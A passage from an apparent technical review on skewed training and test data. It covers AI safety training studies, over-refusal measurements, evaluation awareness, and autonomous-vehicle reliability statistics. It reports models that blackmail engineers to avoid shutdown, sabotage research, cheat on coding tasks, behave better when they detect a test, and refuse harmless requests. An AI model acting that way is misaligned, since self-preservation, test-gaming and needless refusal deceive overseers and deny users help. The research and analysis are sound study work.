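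The operational profile is also uncertain. A provider can count past conversations, but the mix changes as new products appear, and outsiders seldom see the records. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 333 examples of ordinary use from public sources, but warned that the examples probably don't match any provider's real traffic. A developer who doesn't know how often each situation occurs in use can list what they added to the training data but can't calculate importance weights for it.

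Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then teach it how to respond, through example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning. This later training deliberately departs from ordinary use. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models on harmful requests, invented ethical dilemmas, documents written by language models, and conversations that list unneeded tools.

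### Advice about dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic's safety training had missed. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in these scenarios the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

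They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in three scenarios, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of conversations:

| Further training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
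| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios and answers of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model a temporary instruction, such as one to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training on the answers.

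In the advice conversations, the model only discusses a dilemma that the user faces, such as whether to break a norm or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal. Claude drafted and revised each request, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

A separate automated audit looked for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test, even with 85 million tokens, did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

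When the researchers left out the final rewriting of the advice, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. The test-like scenarios had no such rewriting step, so the 28-fold difference in tokens doesn't isolate the effect of training on unfamiliar situations. The advice does offer a way to improve behaviour without training on the test scenarios, so those scenarios remain useful as a check.

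### Stories, documents and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Few of these resembled anything a user would type, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on the documents and stories, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

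In another experiment, researchers took training chats in which a user asks for something harmful, added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the request, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Mixing these chats with the simple ones made misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios fall slightly faster during training. This is rather like varying the textures in a simulator, since the surroundings change while the right response mostly stays the same.

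Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant for training data that contain unwanted behaviour. The developer keeps the bad responses but adds an instruction that asks for them during training, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two groups published the idea in October 2025 under the same main title.

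In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Training reduces an error of −log(p) for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the first Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction lowers the error from 4.6 to 0.1, so training with it puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. This fits the finding that only instructions that described the unwanted trait worked well.

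Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the malicious answers, but the model still wrote insecure code.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four tasks with small open models. In one task, every training example was a program that cheated by returning the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions that requested this cheating, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, probably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. The method also reduced reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong sums, and rudeness in online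 replies.

Small changes in wording could make an instruction much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Developers also have to know which behaviour to name. In preliminary experiments, the protection weakened with longer training. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of these also complied more often with harmful requests in general.

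Tan and colleagues found that the suppressed traits occasionally appeared in ordinary answers and that some new system prompts could bring them back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also reports unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts, as well as poorer learning of the wanted behaviour. Adding a small set of clean examples in different contexts reduced both problems. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work reporting that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning. It also describes a finding that sentences structured like the training instruction can trigger misbehaviour even when they mean the opposite.

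### Randomizing the tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to language models that use software tools. The model uses a tool by writing a call with the tool's name and inputs. The benchmark alters 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each based on a published study or a fault in real software.

The researchers started from ToolRL, a public reinforcement learning recipe that rewards correct tool names and inputs. They kept its code and settings but replaced its 4,000 clean training examples with disturbed ones, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model. The examples covered 16 of the 22 disturbances. The other six were errors that occur while a tool is running, which fixed training examples can't reproduce. The researchers used these six to test whether the training would transfer.

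The table gives the accuracy lost under each group of disturbances, in percentage points:

| Disturbance | Example | Clean training | Randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (4 types) | Typing error in the request | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Extra tools (6) | Second tool with the same name | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading labels (6) | Costlier tool with "Budget" in its name | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Running errors (6) | First call times out | 31.5 | 23.1 |

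On clean tasks, accuracy was 64.3% with randomized training and 63.8% with clean training, a difference well within chance. On disturbed tasks, randomized training raised accuracy from 40.4% to 46.3%. A version trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and disturbed examples did about as well, with 65.8% on clean tasks and 46.1% on disturbed ones, so discarding all the clean examples had no clear benefit.

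The most interesting result is the improvement on running errors, which the model had never trained on. Failures fell from 808 to 702 in 1,194 attempts. The model gave up without making another call about 240 times, down from 380, but it made about 462 wrong calls, up from 428. If a tool sends money or deletes files, a wrong call may do more harm than giving up, so developers should count the two separately.

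Transfer was weaker for misleading labels. Training only on disturbed wording and extra tools raised accuracy on them from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%.

Every task in the benchmark's disturbed set has a fault, whereas presumably only some tasks in real use do. If 5% of real tasks had the same mix of faults, a gain of 5.9 points on those tasks would add only 0.3 points to overall accuracy. The training may still be worthwhile if the failures are expensive. Zhou and colleagues tested single requests rather than long jobs, and trained only one small model this way. Larger models also have the problem. The three models with 32 billion parameters lost between 37 and 51 points when labels were misleading.

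### Refusing harmless requests

Oversampling harmful requests, like oversampling pedestrians, can make a model overestimate how likely they are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful in use, but half are harmful in safety training. If a classifier trained on that mixture gives a request a 90% chance of being harmful, the prior correction lowers this to 0.9%. A language model normally refuses without stating a probability, so the developer can't apply this correction and has to change the training instead, for example by adding harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

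*Blind Refusal* (2026) describes how safety training leads models to refuse harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured such refusals in 21 open-weight models. One refused to help create a website for debate about freedom of speech. Their results for four of the models show how widely the rates vary:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
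|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). *Blind Refusal* cites an earlier study of 32 leading models in which safety scores and refusals of harmless requests had a correlation of 0.89. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right for their samples. Qwen's low rates suggest that a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing many harmless requests. Neither correlation shows how much of the refusal comes from oversampling, because measuring that would require training the same model on different shares of harmful requests.

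Most of the audited models are several generations old. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. Safeguards outside the model can also cause refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions for Claude Fable 5, and attributes such problems to Anthropic's protective policies. A developer should therefore check which part of the system is causing the refusals before changing the training data.

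### Models that recognize tests

The network that Thales trained on real and synthetic images in effect learned a separate rule for each source. A language model could similarly learn separate rules for tests and ordinary use, and behave well whenever a situation looks artificial.

Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from a test or from real use. Depending on the model, a random test record was rated more test-like than a random record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the figures are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

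*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal representations. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would be unreliable.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a "compliance gap" above 1% in only five of 25 models. The gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests in the two settings. Newer models may differ. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43%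 of audit records. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. According to cheema, the report gives little information about whether this made behaviour better or worse.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task on which it often cheated was part of a benchmark. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested an explicit statement rather than the model's own suspicion. If the effect is widespread, though, tests will understate how often such models cheat in use.

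If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even 1,000 test conversations without misbehaviour are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, and more testing of the same kind can't solve this. Training on invented dilemmas may add to the problem, because a model can learn to behave well only in situations that look invented. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect, since the model has to link its behaviour to an instruction that will be absent later.

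Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognizable each test is alongside its results, since any safety case that relies on the test must allow for the model behaving differently in use. Making tests look more like use is difficult. One approach takes a real conversation and has the model under test write a new final response. Li and colleagues tried this, and also tried replacing up to nine messages, but the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected whether the conversation looked like real use.

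## Testing a model whose training data were skewed

A developer can train on any mixture of data that produces a good model, but must either test on data in the same proportions as the operational profile or correct the test result to match it. This is because people take a test result to describe how the model will perform in use. If they hear that a detector has an error rate of 2%, they will expect two errors in every hundred images from the car's camera.

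*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes assessment testing, which estimates how reliable a component will be in operation, from debug testing, which looks for as many faults as possible. It measures reliability as the probability that the component misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile. The hundred hardest night-rain scenes make a good debug test, but the detector's error rate on them is not an estimate of its error rate on a typical journey. Testing only on hard cases can also miss failures in ordinary conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or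 dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Keeping the test set independent

Augmentation, oversampling and synthetic data all produce variants of existing images, which creates extra ways for test material to leak into the training set.

The simplest leak comes from altering images before dividing them into training and test sets. If a developer mirrors and darkens every image first, a random split will leave many test images with an altered copy in the training set. Suppose the detector makes errors on 5% of new night-rain images but on only 1% of those whose copies it trained on. If 40% of the test images have such copies, the measured error rate will be 3.4%, which is plausible enough that the developer could miss the leak.

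Frames from the same drive leak in a similar way, so each drive should go entirely into one set or the other. If two cars recorded the same street on the same wet evening, the team may also need to divide the data by street or date.

Similar frames within the test set also cause trouble because they aren't independent. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of images per drive and ρ is the correlation between errors on images from the same drive. With 5,000 night-rain images from 50 drives and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the images are equivalent to about 460 independent ones. The calculations below assume that every test image comes from a separate scene.

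A generator can leak test data without copying any image exactly. If the team adapts it to all thousand night-rain images and later tests on some of them, the synthetic training images may show the test pedestrians in new poses or on other streets. A search for duplicates would probably miss these images. A simulator can also leak test data if engineers fitted its ranges to the test recordings.

Finally, choosing the best of many models on the same test set makes the reported result too optimistic. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good detectors, each with a different share of night rain in its training data, and reports the best test result. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, the lowest of the 20 error estimates would on average be about 1.9 standard errors too low. In practice the detectors would make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

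To prevent these leaks, the team should set aside the test drives before anyone augments images, fits a generator or searches for difficult cases. It should use the validation set to choose between models, and open the test set only once.

### Correcting a skewed test

Suppose the team tests the finished detector on 10,000 images, half of which show night rain. An image counts as an error if the detector misses a pedestrian or raises a false alarm.

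| Condition | Share of test | Share of use | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 99% | 25 of 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Night rain | 50% | 1% | 250 of 5,000 | 5.0% |

The pooled error rate is 275 in 10,000, or 2.75%. This is about five times the rate that the car's owner would experience, which is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 5.0% = 0.545%.

Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. For any number of condition groups, it is the sum of p_g·e_g, where p_g is the group's share of use and e_g its error rate in the test. If group g has n_g test images, the standard error is

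√( Σ p_g² · e_g · (1 − e_g) / n_g ).

Here the standard error is about 0.10 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.35% to 0.74%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary images. Night rain contributes only about a thousandth of the variance, because the formula squares its 1% share.

The same estimate can be written with importance weights, as

(1/n) · Σ w_i · e_i,

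where e_i is 1 if the detector gets image i wrong and 0 otherwise. Ordinary images have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and night-rain images a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 25 ordinary errors then count as 49.5 and the 250 night-rain errors as 5, which again gives 0.545%. Importance weights can lose their effect when a developer trains a large network with them, but that can't happen here, because the model is already fixed.

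Weighting has a price, which the effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

For these weights it is about 5,100, so the 10,000 skewed images estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as 5,100 matched ones would. The figure is approximate because the calculation leaves out how the errors are distributed between the groups.

In return, the team gets a much more precise estimate of the detector's error rate in night rain. A proportional sample of 10,000 images would contain about 100 from night rain, and the detector would be expected to make five errors on them. Five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11%. About one such sample in eight would contain two errors or fewer, giving a measured error rate less than half the true one. With 250 errors in 5,000 night-rain images, the interval is 4.4% to 5.6%.

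A half-and-half test is more skewed than it needs to be, however. The following table gives the standard errors for three ways of dividing the 10,000 images, in percentage points:

| Night-rain images | Overall error rate | Night-rain error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

Increasing the number of night-rain images from 100 to 1,000 makes the night-rain estimate three times as precise and has almost no downside overall. Whether the team should use more than 1,000 depends on how precise a claim it wants to make about night rain.

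The stratified estimate depends on an accurate operational profile. If night rain makes up 3% of use instead of 1%, the operational error rate becomes 0.635%. This discrepancy of 0.09 percentage points is almost as large as the standard error, and testing more images would not reduce the discrepancy. The team should therefore publish each group's error rate as well as the total, so that an operator in a wetter city can recalculate. With these rates, the total stays below 1% until night rain reaches about 11% of use.

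Weights also correct only for the groups the team has defined. If all the night-rain test images show drizzle, the 5% figure applies only to drizzle, and reweighting night rain against the other groups won't show how well the detector performs in a downpour. If a condition has no test images, there is no error rate to weight.

### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so serious that the team can't accept even a few in testing. Suppose a failure means that the detector loses sight of a pedestrian for long enough to cause a collision, and that no failures occur in n independent trials that match use. If the true probability of failure were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the largest plausible value of q:

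q ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. Saying so with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 such trials.

Nuclear engineers have long used this method. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) describes the computer-based system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Engineers tested the system on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most once per thousand demands.

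The international standard IEC 61508 states the assumptions behind such a claim. There must be more than 100 independent tests, and they must follow the same distribution as operation. None may fail, and the testers must recognize every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo note that the last condition is easy to meet for a reactor, because every simulated emergency should cause a shutdown. It is harder for a camera in night rain, where the people who label the test images may overlook the same dark figures that the detector misses.

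A deliberately skewed test violates the assumption about distributions, and Bishop and Povyakalo work out what the tester can still claim. Suppose demands on the system fall into separate classes. Class i makes up a share p_i of use, receives n_i tests and has an unknown failure probability q_i. If no test fails, then with confidence 1 − α the overall failure probability is at most

max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α).

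The derivation starts from the chance of seeing no failures, which is at most exp(−Σ n_i·q_i). It rules out any set of failure probabilities that makes this chance less than α, so the sum of n_i·q_i can't exceed ln(1/α). Raising the failure probability of class i increases this sum in proportion to n_i and the overall failure probability in proportion to p_i. The worst case is therefore when the sum is at its limit and comes entirely from the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. The formula is close to exact when that class has plenty of tests, and overestimates the worst-case failure probability when it has few.

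For the detector, the 95% limits after 10,000 trials without a serious failure would be:

| Night rain's share of use | 100 night-rain trials | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.033% | 0.059% |
| 3% | 0.090% | 0.032% | 0.058% |

The proportional test gives the lowest limit if the operational profile is right, but the limit triples if night rain is three times as common as expected. With 1,000 night-rain trials, the limit hardly changes. A skewed test can therefore protect a safety claim against errors in the profile.

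Bishop and Povyakalo also give a rule for how many tests to add. If a class's share of use might be higher than expected by Δp, adding N·Δp tests of that class preserves the original limit, where N is the original number of tests. Guarding against a rise in night rain's share from 1% to 3% would take 200 extra night-rain trials. In their example, one of five classes receives only 6 of 3,000 tests. If its share of use is 10.2% instead of 0.2%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class lowers the limit to 0.22%, and adding 300 tests to every class restores it to 0.1%.

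In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative limits that account for testers' doubts about whether their trials are independent. They too assume that testing has revealed no failures.

All these limits apply only to conditions that the tests cover. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add a term for use outside the ODD. As nobody can test everything there, they assume that the component always fails in such conditions:

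overall failure probability ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out) + p_out,

where p_test is the limit from testing and p_out the probability that an input comes from outside the ODD. In their example, a stop-sign detector must fail on fewer than 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 representative images, it may miss at most 148 signs. If 0.05% of use falls outside the ODD, p_test has to be below 0.15%, and the allowance drops to about 105.

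### Accelerated tests of driving systems

Drivers in Michigan average about three crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would have to drive a million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, and the developer might have to repeat the test after every software update. Researchers therefore make dangerous situations far more common in the test than on the road, then use importance weights to recover the true crash rate.

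Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, did this in simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly imitate recorded human driving, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network chooses. The crash rate in normal traffic is then approximately

(1/n) · Σ P(crash | x_i) · P(x_i)/q(x_i),

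where x_i is everything that the other cars do in test i, P(x_i) is its probability in normal traffic and q(x_i) its probability in the test. The ratio is the importance weight, which multiplies up over the steps of the drive. If human drivers would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times and the network makes it happen half the time, that step contributes a factor of 0.0002.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can both occur in normal traffic and lead to a crash. The test may make such situations rarer than in real traffic, but it must not exclude any of them.

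Measuring the crash rate to within 30% for 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway took 190 million ordinary simulated tests but only about 91,000 accelerated ones. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the accelerated tests, so each counted on average as a twenty-thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary tests to check the method, and found that the weighted rates matched the ordinary ones for each type of crash. When they tested a real car among simulated vehicles, 156 tests were enough on one test track and 117 on another.

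A tester can still choose q badly. In one version, the network learned from tests that followed its own current choices. It produced more and more crashes during training, but its tests underestimated the true rate. In general, a tester who concentrates on a few kinds of crash will seldom see the others, which would carry very large weights if they occurred. Most runs then give too low an estimate, even if the average over infinitely many runs is correct.

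*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem for language models. The method collects failures from an amplified version of a model, which fails more often than the original. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 responses were failures. Weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the amplified one gives an estimate of the original failure rate. The estimate has high variance when a few failures account for most of the total weight, and a batch of practical size can miss failures that the amplified model rarely produces. The paper therefore compares the weighted estimate with a second estimate from the same batch, extrapolated from how the failure rate changes with amplification.

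Limits for rare failures also need adjusting. The 3/n rule treats every trial as a success or failure, but a weighted failure can count for anything from zero to the largest possible weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a limit that depends on that largest weight and on how much the weighted results vary in the sample. A tester should report both quantities and the share of the estimate that comes from the most heavily weighted failure.

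The weights also depend on a realistic model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, crashes caused by cutting in will receive about half the weight they should. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing crash rates. Their simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was similar. They had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density or speed.

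Liu and colleagues used accelerated tests and estimated that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They tested it only by day, in dry weather and on roads with a speed limit of 30 mph. Feng and colleagues had varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, and suggested that others add weather. The framework also assumes that the car's sensors and software work correctly and tests what the car decides to do, so a good result would not show that the camera detects pedestrians in night rain.

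### Why the usual generalization bounds do not carry over

The usual bounds from statistical learning theory cover only new data from the training distribution. If the team trains the detector on data that is 20% night rain, the bounds cover only new data with that same share. At the error rates measured above, the detector's error is 1.4% on that mixture and 0.545% in use.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound for a change of distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a given family satisfies

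ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d̂ + 4·√( (2d·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

The left-hand side, ε_T(h), is the model's error in use, and ε_S(h) is its error on the training distribution.

The quantity d̂ estimates how much the training and operational distributions differ in ways that matter to this family of models. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of operational inputs. The true divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. Estimating it takes only unlabelled images, because measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct answers.

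The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from samples. Here m′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and d is the family's VC dimension.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the training distribution and error in use that any single model in the family can achieve. If no model can do well on both, training on one can't be expected to produce a good model for the other.

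The proof uses that best joint model, h*, as a stand-in for the correct answers. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. By the definition of the divergence, this disagreement rate exceeds the rate on training data by at most half the divergence. On training data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

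For the detector, the bound is very loose. Suppose the family contains two models that disagree on every night-rain image and nowhere else. They disagree on 20% of the training data and 1% of operational inputs, so half the divergence is 19 percentage points. Even without the last two terms, the bound allows an error of 20.4% in use. It is this loose because it must hold for every model in the family, including one that errs only on kinds of image that are more common in use than in training. The stratified estimate avoids this problem because the team has measured where this detector's errors fall.

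The square-root term can also be too large to be useful. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, it is still about 2.5 with 100 million unlabelled images, although no error rate can exceed 1. The remaining term, λ, can't generally be estimated without labelled data from deployment, as Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A team that has such data can test the model on them directly.

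Reweighting the training data until the divergence is small is also risky. Stavropoulos notes that it can raise λ by any amount without the developer noticing. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) mentions alternatives that replace λ with a measure of how much the correct answers change, but says that earlier versions of this measure couldn't be estimated either.

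Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 such bounds to see whether any was usable. None of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. Only three bounds contained no unknown terms, and these assumed that the shift was a covariate shift and that every input that occurs in use could also occur in training. Unlabelled data can't confirm that a shift is a covariate shift.

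Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for networks that classify digits or chest X-rays. At first, every bound allowed an error above 100%. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to find a good starting point for the network and calculated the bound from the rest. The tightest bound that a developer could calculate used importance weights.

### Certifying a model or declining to

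Another approach gives up on a bound that covers every shift. In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from use. It either outputs a model or rejects. In the simplest version, some rule in a known family gives the correct answer everywhere, and the algorithm must meet two conditions with high probability:

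- Soundness: if it accepts, the model's error in use is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs in use have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The first condition has to hold for any operational inputs whatever. The second prevents the algorithm from meeting the first by always rejecting.

One method works for rules that divide the inputs with a straight boundary through a known centre. With enough training data, the algorithm can narrow the boundary's location to a thin region and label every input outside it correctly. It then measures what fraction of unlabelled operational inputs fall in that region. If only 0.2% do, the model's error in use can't be much above 0.2%, however the rest of the inputs have shifted.

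A second method compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs, such as the average brightness of a pixel or the average product of two pixels' brightness. If the moments of the data met in use are close to those of the training data, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training data and accepts. The method works for decision trees and combinations of several straight boundaries, but the number of moments grows quickly. A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has about 46 billion moments up to the fourth order.

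Klivans and colleagues also proved that certification can be much harder than ordinary learning. For convex regions, the time needed for certification grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while for ordinary learning the exponent grows only with roughly the square root of that number. If no rule in the family is exactly right, the guaranteed error must also include a multiple of λ. The takeoff model that omits air temperature shows why, because nobody can tell from unlabelled altitudes and speeds that warmer air has changed the correct answer.

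*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to neural networks that predict a number. Its guarantee limits the error in use to the best achievable training error plus λ plus ε. Error here is the root-mean-square difference from the correct value. The guarantee requires no assumption about the inputs in use, but the training inputs must not contain too many extreme values, and the labels in use must meet a similar limit.

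The results are strongest for networks with one hidden layer of smooth "sigmoid" units and training inputs within a fixed range. Under a further technical condition on the training data, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the required accuracy. For more general networks, it can grow as 2 to the power k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, where k is the number of units in the first layer, t is the depth and ε is the error. With 100 units, three layers and an error of 0.1, the exponent is 40,000. For training inputs within a fixed range, the running times match the best known without a shift, so much of the running time comes from the difficulty of learning networks with any guarantee at all.

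These algorithms also train their own model by fitting polynomials, so they can't certify a detector the team has already trained in the usual way. Modern detectors are far too large for the algorithms to finish running on them.

Work in 2026 has clarified the theory but has not removed these limits. Stavropoulos observes that the earlier guarantees allow up to three times the best achievable error even when there is no distribution shift, and proposes a stricter standard that removes the separate training-error term but keeps λ. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an algorithm that accepts or rejects a whole data set can be used to build one that abstains on single inputs, which is closer to what a monitor in a car must do.

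The algorithm is guaranteed to accept only when the training and operational inputs have the same distribution, so it may reject a good model if the team trains on 20% night rain and the car encounters 1%. Sampling the training data in proportion to use would restore the guarantee but remove the deliberate mismatch. For the detector, labelling a few thousand operational images is much simpler. Certifying a model without labels would be more useful where correct answers arrive late, as they do for a model that predicts whether a patient will fall ill within ten years.

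## What the assurance argument must add

Before the car goes on sale, the team must convince a reviewer that its pedestrian detector is safe enough. It does this with an assurance argument, a structured case made of claims, evidence and the reasoning that joins them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments at the British safety consultancy Adelard. They start from a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and break it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. Each step also needs a "side claim", which explains why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one.

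They also expect the team to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose the team claims that the detector misses at most 10% of pedestrians in night rain. A second test with a miss rate of 15% would rebut the claim. Finding that the test images came from the same drives as the training images would undercut it. Most objections to a deliberate mismatch are undercutting defeaters.

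### The argument from matched data

With matched data, the argument for the detector can be short:

1. The ODD and the operational profile describe how people will use the car.
2. The team sampled its training and test images independently from that profile.
3. The labels are correct.
4. No test image, or near copy of one, is in the training set.
5. The trained detector makes few enough errors on the test set.
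6. The detector will therefore make about as few errors in use.
7. The rest of the car can cope with errors at that rate.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Driving logs and weather records support the profile, though they describe only past conditions. The sampling plan supports independence, which is hard to achieve when a camera records thirty frames a second. A second group of annotators can check the labels, and a search for drives that appear in more than one set can check that the sets are separate. The last premise needs a safety analysis of the brakes, radar and driver, because camera data cannot establish it.

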